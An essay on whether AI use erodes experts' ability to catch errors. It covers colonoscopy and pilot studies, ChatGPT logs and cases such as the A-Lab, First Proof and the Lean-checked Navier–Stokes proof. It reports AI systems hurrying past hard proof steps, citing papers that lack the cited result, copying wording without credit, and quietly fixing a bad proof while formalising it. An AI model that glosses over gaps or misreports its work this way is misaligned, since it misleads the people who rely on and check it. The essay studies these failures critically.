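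The comparison has limits. A 747 keeps moving while its pilot thinks, but a scientist can usually stop and spend an afternoon on one strange number. She can also look up a procedure she has forgotten. (The pilots had charts, however, and many of their errors came from not consulting them at the right moment.)

Casner and colleagues also considered whether pilots could keep their thinking skills by closely following what the computer did, without doing the work themselves. About every two minutes, they asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when they used the navigation computer and 5% of the time when they didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors when the computer was off, with a correlation of 0.56. Because the sample was only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from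 about 0.1 to 0.8.

If attentive supervision preserves a skill, scientists who closely follow what their AI systems do might not need to work by hand at all. The study doesn't establish that supervision has this effect, because pilots who find navigation difficult may also be more prone to distraction. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice and closer monitoring, but they doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a machine that seldom fails.

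### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most widely reported evidence that AI itself causes deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems now examine the video as the doctor works and flag suspicious spots on the screen. In a Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who had worked with such a system got worse at finding adenomas without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes and critiques the study in detail.

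Four Polish centres introduced the AI system in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied only the 1,443 examinations done without AI, comparing those from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

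| Colonoscopies without AI | Before the system arrived (795) | After it arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average number of adenomas | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average number of advanced adenomas | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients.

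Zhou's main objection is that the doctors examined different patients before and after AI was introduced. The researchers adjusted for the known differences. For example, women made up 62% of the earlier patients and 55% of the later ones, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before, a slightly larger fall than in the raw figures. Unrecorded differences are harder to dismiss. Zhou could not tell whether all the later patients had been assigned at random to examinations without AI. If doctors steered patients who seemed likely to have adenomas towards examinations with AI, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

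All four centres adopted the system, so the study also had no comparison group of doctors working without AI. Anything else that changed that winter, such as staffing or workload, could have contributed to the fall.

The study did not report withdrawal times either. Doctors do most of their searching while they slowly withdraw the instrument, and those who hurry find less. If the doctors hurried more in the later months because their waiting lists had grown, AI did not cause the decline. They might also have hurried because they had come to regard examinations without AI as less important. In that case AI would have caused the decline, but not by destroying a skill.

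Budzyń and colleagues suggest that continuous exposure makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. That describes a loss of effort more than a loss of ability. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. Zhou mentions another possible mechanism, from an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos that an AI system was marking. A doctor used to waiting for the marks might search less widely without them. The distinction matters because a warning might be enough to restore effort or change a habit, but not to bring back a lost skill.

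Critics also point out that the other measures did not clearly fall, though this objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas. That number fell by about a fifth, almost exactly in proportion to the main measure, and the fall just missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, showed no decline, but they were so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half. So the study leaves open whether the doctors missed anything dangerous.

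The same technology generally helps doctors while they are using it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection for doctors at every skill level. But Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried a system for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it.

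Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may overstate how much it helps. If the doctors who worked without AI had used it before, their unaided performance might already have declined. Zhou finds this hard to judge without knowing which doctors in each trial had previously used AI.

The Polish result deserves to be taken seriously because the fall was large and remained after adjustment. But it is one study of 19 doctors, and Yuichi Mori, who took part in it, says that others need to confirm it. Scientific American reports a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey is evidence only of worry, since people can worry about a loss that never happens, and those who have lost a skill without noticing may not worry.

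### Working without a tool and catching its errors

The researchers in Poland assessed how doctors performed "when AI was not in use", as one of them told HMP Global Learning Network. The pilots who navigated by beacon were also doing without a computer what they normally did with one. These studies show how well people could carry on if a tool failed or its maker withdrew it. The accountants in a 2018 study described in Scientific American faced that situation. They had used an automated, non-AI accounting system for more than a decade, and by the time they lost it they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

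None of this measures how well people catch a tool's errors while using it, an ability that can change separately from unaided performance. Someone who favours retention may therefore be wrong to conclude from the Polish result that doctors who use AI have become worse at checking it, and someone who favours the upward shift may be wrong to call unaided performance irrelevant because the AI will be there.

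Suppose 100 patients each have one adenoma. The AI system marks 90 and misses 10, and the doctor confirms every one it marks. Working alone, the doctor used to find 75 of the 100, including 6 of the 10 the system misses. After a year of using the system, she finds only 60 alone.

If she still finds those 6, she and the system together find 96, as before. Her unaided performance has fallen, but their combined total has not, because the system marks every adenoma she has stopped finding. If she finds only 1 of the 10, she and the system together find 91, and five more patients go home with an undetected adenoma. A study of her work on days without AI would report the same fall from 75 to 60 in both cases.

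The reverse happened with the British mammogram readers in Section 4, who had kept their skill but often failed to use it on cancers that the AI had missed. So knowing how well people perform without a tool isn't enough to predict how well they will check its output.

To find out which had happened in Poland, researchers would have to look at the examinations that Budzyń and colleagues excluded. They would need to count the adenomas that doctors found on AI days without a mark from the system, and use a further examination to count those that both doctor and system had missed. If doctors found fewer unmarked adenomas as the months went by, that would be direct evidence that they were getting worse at checking the system. The researchers would have to keep the software fixed, because an update that made the system miss fewer adenomas could produce the same decline.

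The pilots' broken instruments are a partial exception, because the pilots had to catch a machine's error while using it. But the errors were in the instruments, not in the navigation computer's decisions. A wrong but sensible-looking route from the computer might have been harder to catch than an altimeter that disagreed with the one beside it.

A trial at Anthropic, also described by Scientific American, tested an ability closer to what scientists need. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Because the engineers were randomly assigned to use AI or work without it, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish comparison. But the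 trial measured what they learned in one session, not whether they kept skills they already had, so they are more like the plant scientist's student than the plant scientist. It also does not show whether the AI users would have learned the material later, or how well they would have diagnosed the errors with AI's help.

### How scientists respond to ChatGPT's answers

The largest study of scientists comes from OpenAI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

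This is mildly encouraging for people who worry about automation bias, because scientists who accepted everything ChatGPT wrote would have no reason to follow up more on the hard requests. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a web page presenting the findings, says that scientists "stay involved even after delegating tasks to ChatGPT".

The logs, however, record only conversations, so they miss any checking done elsewhere. If the plant scientist found the mistake in ChatGPT's analysis with a spreadsheet and fixed it herself, her log would look the same as that of a colleague who pasted the report straight into a paper. Another colleague might ask for a shorter summary, which would count as a revision even though he had checked nothing. The true rate of checking could therefore be well above or well below a third.

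Even a real request for a check goes back to the system that made the error, so the check is not independent. The study's headline figure also groups pointed questions about a suspected fault with a simple "are you sure?".

The finding about expertise also has several possible explanations. Scientists may follow up on difficult requests because they know enough to doubt the answers, because ChatGPT does worse on such requests, or because the answers need more rounds of revision. The study measured how much expertise the request needed, not how much the scientist had. Comparing experts and novices who sent the same request would reveal more about skill, but only if the researchers also knew which answers were wrong.

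In a separate survey of 251 scientists, reported in UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting ChatGPT's answers. This checking takes up some of the time they save by using it. The figure doesn't show how many errors they find.

All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, whose product they studied. Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid contractor there, Shan is an employee, and Chatterji has posts at both OpenAI and Duke University. Their report has not been peer reviewed. It is still worth considering, since few people outside OpenAI could have obtained these messages, but that limited access also makes the study hard for others to repeat. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) lists other limitations. To protect privacy,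 a program sorted the messages and no human read them to check the sorting. The scientists had also chosen to join a free plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

The plan began only in July 2026, too recently for its logs to show anyone's skills fading. Even several years of logs would be hard to interpret. If scientists followed up on a third of requests in 2026 and a tenth in 2030, they might have become complacent, or ChatGPT might have become more reliable. Only someone who knew how many errors remained in the answers could tell which.

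Al Bayan also reports that more than a quarter of the scientists had used ChatGPT to assess or review manuscripts, although some journals restrict or forbid this in peer review. An author who relies on ChatGPT may count on a reviewer to catch what she missed, without knowing that the reviewer relies on it too.

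## Case reports: how errors in machine-made science were found

People who expose an error in published science usually explain how they found it. Their accounts concern real results that machines helped to produce, so they are more relevant to the dispute than evidence from rigged calculators or broken altimeters. The important details of each case are what the machine produced, what was wrong with it, who or what found the error, and which skill, if any, the finder used.

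### A robot laboratory and its new compounds

The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Software proposes recipes, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and more software decides whether the product is the intended compound. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they presented these as novel materials. With some human help, the total rose to 43.

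The software identified each powder by X-ray diffraction. A crystal contains regularly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles. For layers a distance $d$ apart and X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$, the smallest such angle satisfies

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

A detector that moves around the sample records a series of peaks. Their positions show the spacings in the crystal, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

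To interpret the peaks, a chemist proposes one or more crystal structures, and a program calculates the pattern they would produce. In the standard method, called Rietveld refinement, the program then adjusts the spacings, the amount of each compound and other details to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\,(y_i^{\text{measured}} - y_i^{\text{calculated}})^2$$

where $y_i$ is the intensity at each angle and $w_i$ gives precise measurements more weight. The program returns a best fit even if nobody proposed the right structure. The chemist therefore has to look for measured peaks that the model lacks, and for peaks in the model that the sample lacks. She also has to ask whether some other structure would fit as well.

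Leeman, Liu and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, reanalysed the A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They traced the published graphs with software and refitted the curves, which they admit is a crude substitute for the original data. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found fault with the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the laboratory classed as full successes, in some cases for more than one reason.

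| Fault | Compounds out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to prove anything | 18 |
| The fitted structure was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a known disordered version existed | 24 |
| The compound was already on record | 3 |

The oxide Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the most common fault. In the predicted crystal, layers containing nickel alternate with layers without it, so the arrangement repeats every 4.2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For the usual copper X-rays, with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula gives a $\theta$ of about 10.6°. Diffraction graphs show twice this angle, so the predicted crystal should produce a peak at 21.1°. If the magnesium and nickel atoms sit at random instead, all the layers are the same on average, so the repeat distance halves and the first peak from these layers comes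 at about 43°. The measured pattern had no peak at 21.1°, which fits the random arrangement.

A short calculation confirmed that the powder was a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a material chemists have studied for years. The two oxides mix in any proportion, and the width of the crystal's repeating unit shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium, from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's figure was 4.203, about a quarter of the way down, which matches a recipe in which a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel.

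For some other compounds, diffraction could not distinguish the claimed material from a known one. The A-Lab reported an oxide of lead, tin and antimony in which the tin and antimony atoms have fixed places. Chemists had already described a version in the 1980s in which those atoms are arranged randomly. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the two versions give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues argued that nobody should claim a new compound when a known one explains the data.

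The A-Lab team replied in a correction to the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explain that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They refitted the patterns by hand and upheld the machine's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new fits. (These 36 compounds are not quite the same set as the 36 in the table.)

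Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper counts either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Leeman and colleagues wanted evidence of order, because in most cases the compound would have been new only if it was ordered. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports the automated synthesis but only a narrower claim of novelty, which seems fair.

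The critics used several skills, some much harder to acquire than others. A student can learn in an afternoon to notice a large peak that the model doesn't fit, and a database search will find a compound that is already on record. But the critics also had to know how such oxides behave to suspect that atoms were randomly mixed where the prediction showed them ordered, and they had to be able to do the A-Lab's analysis themselves to redo the fits. Now that they have described the problem, a program could try known disordered compounds in every fit before reporting a new compound. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contained no disordered compounds, so someone first had to know to look for them elsewhere.

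da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, connect the case to deskilling. They recall Lisanne Bainbridge's argument from 1983 that automation leaves people to handle only the rare, difficult failures while taking away the practice they need to do it. They fear that young scientists in automated laboratories will never learn when to doubt a result. That may happen, but it is not what went wrong at the A-Lab. Its team could fit diffraction patterns by hand, as the correction shows, and had at first relied on the automatic fits. Like the British mammogram readers in Section 4, they had a skill and did not use it when it was needed.

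### A reversed sign

Geoffrey Chang's retracted protein structures are an older case, and a more troubling one for people who trust in skill. In 2001 Chang, a crystallographer at the Scripps Research Institute in California, published a structure for MsbA, a bacterial protein that moves fatty molecules across the cell membrane. The structure attracted great interest because related proteins pump drugs out of cancer cells. His laboratory then published several more structures.

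Many of the reflections from a protein crystal come in pairs that would be equally bright if the crystal contained only light atoms. Heavy atoms make one of each pair slightly brighter, and crystallographers use the sign of the difference to distinguish the molecule from its mirror image. Chang's laboratory used a program, not part of any standard package, that swapped the two members of each pair. The team therefore built its model of the protein into a mirror image of the real map.

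A specialist should notice a mirror-image protein structure, because proteins are made of building blocks of one handedness and their helices nearly always twist to the right. But the first MsbA data had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms, at which a helix looks like a plain rod. Chang and his co-authors explained in their retraction that the refinement method also allowed the wrong model to match the data reasonably well. Everyone who examined the structure was therefore seeing evidence the program had already corrupted. Hundreds of later papers cited the work, and biochemists whose results conflicted with it had trouble publishing them.

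In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher of ETH Zurich published the structure of a related protein, Sav1866, at a resolution of 3 ångströms. The two structures should have looked alike, but they didn't. Chang went back to his data, found the swapped pairs and began retracting five papers that December.

Dawson and Locher had all the skills of crystallography, and they exposed the error by solving another structure. Nobody had found it by inspecting Chang's. This is Section 2's case of checking a result by producing an answer another way, and it favours keeping people who can do the work. However, an easier check would also have exposed the error. Running the program on good data from a protein with a known structure would have revealed the mirror image at once. Such a test is like checking a balance with a known mass, and it requires much less skill than solving a new structure.

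### Two AI papers and the people who had done the work

In a more recent case, the checkers were well prepared because they had already researched the same questions themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and computing time for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables is given data that differ from the data it can handle. A researcher who had worked on each human paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as if for the conference.

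Both authors rejected the papers they reviewed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, but their conclusions did not follow from the results. In the study of tables, the agent tried six measures based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such measure would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy" and added that much of the paper repeated earlier work. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, thought the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and chosen its methods after the fact.

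A reviewer can see that six failures can't prove a general impossibility without having built a detector. Reviewers need to know the literature to notice that a paper repeats earlier work, but someone with interactional expertise would know it too. So although the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, much of what they found did not obviously depend on that work.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Each agent had to submit its drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and over about fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It criticised both the argument from six measures and the hand-picked traits. But it listed these faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.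 The human reviewers' main advantage was knowing which faults were fatal. This skill differs from the ability to find faults, and the study can't show how the reviewers acquired it.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so it might have rejected good ones too. Both human reviewers co-wrote the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but newer models may do better.

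### Specialists grading proofs

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tested AI systems three times in 2026 on problems whose solutions were known to their contributors but not yet public. *First Proof* (2026), which launched the project in February, set ten problems without a formal grading scheme. When the organisers tried publicly available models, they got confident proofs of all ten problems, but two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI said that as many as six of its own attempts were probably correct, and mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* acknowledges that people chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

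The organisers took more care in June. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists to grade the resulting 39 proofs. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They counted a gap as minor only if they judged that a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair.

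Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one system. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this total as one system's score. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, puts the best system's score at six or seven.

The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried past the hardest ones. Sometimes the systems asserted that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result. Human mathematicians leave out steps too, because no journal would print every one, so a referee has to know which omissions are harmless. People probably learn this by trying to fill such gaps themselves. First Proof can't confirm that, because all its referees were specialists. A test would have to compare the errors they caught with those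 caught by people who had read about the field but never proved anything in it.

Some faults could be found without a specialist's skill at proving things. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem that closely resembled a theorem about paper Möbius bands he had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Several solutions borrowed his wording and even his labels without citing him, which text-comparison software could have caught.

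First Proof (2026) reports that the best score had risen to nine out of ten by October. ProofCouncil, which an academic team built on several companies' models, achieved that score at a cost of $1,888. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems for $36, and a system built on a freely downloadable model solved none. Thirty reviewers again graded the solutions. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten, so a correct proof could still mislead readers about where its ideas came from.

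The organisers also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, since a specialist has to spend time reading them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. By declining, Siege gave the referees two wrong proofs to read, compared with Astra's three, but the proofs it submitted were no more likely to be right than Astra's.

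### 722 manuscripts and a black hole

Most of the mathematics that AI now produces does not get thirty referees. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming advances on hundreds of problems. By mid-month it had withdrawn three and revised 14, according to Hindustan Times' *As AI cracks hard Math, how will my son’s generation thrive?*.

Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate depends on how many manuscripts mathematicians read closely. A rate of 2.4% would be remarkably good if they had read all 722, but if they had read only 50, about a third of those would have needed changes. The count also doesn't show what was wrong, how serious it was or who noticed, so this case provides almost no evidence yet about which skills matter.

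*What the Machine Invented* (2026), an early outside look at part of the release, covers 38 groups of results chosen because they concern prominent problems. Some seem to contain new constructions, while others adapt earlier work that deserves fuller acknowledgement. These judgements rest on incomplete literature searches, and the paper calls for specialists to check them.

Earlier in 2026, Cecilia Garraffo, a colleague of the Harvard astronomer Alyssa Goodman, asked AI systems to solve a hard problem about a spinning black hole. Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper, but when Garraffo read it closely, she found that it repackaged existing ideas. According to Hindustan Times, her expertise let her see what was missing. That is plausible, because a reader new to the subject could not have known which ideas were old. But the account is brief and second-hand, and it doesn't establish whether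 she needed to be able to do the calculation or only to know the field. By contrast, ChatGPT resolved within minutes a problem in Goodman's data that she had worked on for years.

### Mistakes that experts missed

Machines and new data can also expose skilled people's errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Mathematicians wrote the problems and others reviewed them, but some still contained errors, which Epoch later corrected.

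Expert review is therefore an imperfect standard for machines to meet. When the official answer to a problem was wrong, a system that solved it correctly lost a mark. Strong AI systems can help find these errors, because when several of them agree on a different answer, the official one is worth rechecking. A person or another independent check still has to determine which answer is wrong.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom didn't need to prove anything to correct the claim, but he did need to know that a problem listed as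 open in his database might already have been solved elsewhere.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale at First Proof. While the organisers were choosing problems for June, one contributor withdrew a problem after an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Even people who have worked in a field for decades can't read everything, and a machine that searches well can find papers they have missed without being better at mathematics.

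Even the A-Lab helped reveal some human mistakes. Its robots repeatedly tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen, but always got the simpler compound LaMnO₃. Chemists know LaMnO₃ well, yet the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets wrongly predicted that it would be highly unstable. In another case, the A-Lab team traced a failed synthesis to poorly chosen settings in the database, which made a common oxide of ytterbium look less stable than it is. In both cases, the failed experiments showed that something was wrong, and scientists worked out what it was. Someone who knew only how to operate the robots would probably have blamed the recipe.

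### How many people looked

Like the engineering record in Section 3, these reports leave out errors that were easily caught before they did any harm. They also leave out errors that nobody found, so they can't show how often skilled people catch one. Suppose AI systems make 100 errors. Simple software tests remove 50 before publication, specialists later expose 10 in print, and 40 remain undiscovered. Specialists would seem indispensable because they found every error in the published record, though they caught only a tenth of the total. Readers of that record wouldn't know that the software had caught five times as many, or that both had missed 40.

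A report also names the person who found the error and not the skilled people who missed it. Suppose each specialist who reads a flawed paper has a 3% chance of spotting the flaw, independently of the others. If 100 read it, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

If only 20 read it, the chance falls to about 46%. So a field might catch most of its errors even though almost every skilled reader misses them, and it could lose much of that protection while still having plenty of experts. In practice, readers are not independent. The crystallographers who read Chang's work all saw the same corrupted map, so adding more of them would have helped very little.

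Famous papers get more scrutiny. The A-Lab's paper appeared in *Nature*, and Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, set out his objections in widely read threads on social media. A less prominent paper with the same faults might have gone unexamined. The First Proof gradings and the study by Kirgis and colleagues avoid this bias, because experts reviewed everything the systems submitted. But nobody had planted known errors in those papers and proofs, so any proof with a gap that every referee missed was recorded as correct.

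## Tests of machine checkers: proof assistants and AI reviewers

If machines could catch the errors in scientific work, fewer people would need the skill to do it. Researchers have tested two kinds of machine checker. A proof assistant such as Lean almost never accepts a step that doesn't follow, but it works only on proofs written in a formal language. An AI reviewer is a language model that lists the faults it finds in a paper. It can work on any kind of science, but it misses errors and raises false alarms.

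### What a proof assistant checks

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician can write the numbers as $2x$ and $2y$ and note that their sum is $2(x+y)$. In Lean, she first has to define "even" as twice some whole number and state the theorem. She then gives $x+y$ as the number whose double is the sum, and Lean checks that $2x+2y$ equals $2(x+y)$. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote it.

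Formalising mathematics in a proof assistant catches errors that skilled people miss. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes formalising 33 pieces of human-written mathematics about optimisation under uncertainty, 22 of them from one book. This exposed 28 discrepancies in the sources, such as an unstated condition that an argument needed. Authors had already corrected only three.

But Lean checks only what someone has written in its language, which may not be what they meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that goes roughly as follows. A textbook defines $k$ as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because any $n$ is equal to $n+0$. An AI system nevertheless translates the definition into Lean and proves a theorem with it:

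```
noncomputable def k : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | ∀ x y : Nat, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : Rat := 1 / (k + 1)
theorem expand : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The first line defines $k$ as the least element of the set of numbers that are not such sums. The second defines a fraction $r$ from $k$, and the third proves an identity about $r$ by ordinary algebra. Lean accepts this because, by convention, `sInf` gives the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The set is empty here, so $k$ is 0 and $r$ is 1. Lean would also accept a proof that $k$ is less than ten, and anyone who had read only the textbook would take that as a fact about an actual least element. Someone who knows the convention, or who tries a few values of $n$, can spot the mistake in a minute, even if they can't prove anything difficult.

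### The Navier–Stokes proof and its formal version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that a smooth force can push a fluid from rest so that its speed grows without limit within a finite time, which would be such a breakdown. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) says this kind of work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently.

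Scientific American wrote at the time that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the theorem, provided the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. But Lean did not check the 166-page paper that OpenAI also published for people to read. In October, Bastounis and his two co-authors reported two places where the paper and the Lean files differ.

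One is a lemma about the equation $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ is a derivative in a fixed direction and $F$ is a known function of two variables that repeats in both. The lemma limits the size of the solution $\varphi$. If $\|F\|_{C^m}$ is the largest value that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$ reaches, the paper claims that

$$\|\varphi\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The corresponding theorem in Lean has $m+5$ where the paper has $m+4$. The Lean version is weaker, because anyone who uses it must control one more derivative of $F$.

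Somebody who knows Fourier series can check the paper's version by hand. $F$ can be written as a sum of waves with frequencies $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ well-behaved derivatives, the amplitudes of the waves shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ adds at most one power of $|k|$, by an earlier bound in the paper, and taking $m$ derivatives adds $m$ more, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency near $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $1/r^2$, which is finite. The paper's estimate therefore appears to be right, and the Lean proof just used a less efficient argument. Here a person's unassisted skill can settle a question that the Lean files leave open.

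The other, deeper mismatch is in a bound used to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two flows, whereas the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof reaches its bound by a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

AI systems are likely to produce such mismatches because they typically revise their Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean will accept any valid proof of the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When told to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the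 result. A student who had written the bad proof and was told only that Lean had accepted it would go on believing it was correct.

The mismatches don't show that OpenAI's theorem is false, or even that its paper contains an error. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about the paper's correctness, though they suspect it contains more mismatches. Hansen believes the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the paper needs referees as much as any other.

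This matters because mathematicians hope to learn from the paper. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they believe the proof is correct but have learned very little from it so far. The Lean files may not be much easier to learn from. Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measured 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal mathematics and found that 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them. In Lean's main library, written mostly by people, the figure was 13%.

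The prize institute had not ruled on the September result when Hindustan Times discussed it in October. Some mathematicians argue that a proof with an outside force does not answer the question most of them had in mind. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In late November, researchers announced AI-assisted solutions to a central question about the same Navier–Stokes equations and to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Specialists in formal proof have certified the Riemann proof, but nobody outside the team has checked the new Navier–Stokes claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that a computer has checked and no person has read in full.

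### Judging whether the statement matches the question

OpenAI announced a proof for another prize problem, showing that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, stands on a firm mathematical footing. Five physicists examined the formalisation, which runs to about a million lines of code, to judge whether its formal statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they confirmed that it matched the first part. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

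This is the clearest case yet of an upward shift of skill in mathematics, because the physicists vouched for a result whose proof they could not fully follow. It doesn't show how much skill such judgements take, since OpenAI chose people who were already experts. The judgements are also harder for some problems than for others. The Riemann hypothesis takes a line or two to state once the zeta function is defined in Lean, whereas stating a result about Yang–Mills theory first requires defining what it means for such a theory to exist.

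Mathematicians usually test a definition by checking whether it includes the examples it should, excludes the ones it shouldn't, and has the simple consequences they expect. People probably get good at this by proving things, but it is much easier than proving the theorem. The correctness of a Lean-checked theorem now depends on this skill of testing definitions, which someone could keep after losing the ability to produce a long proof.

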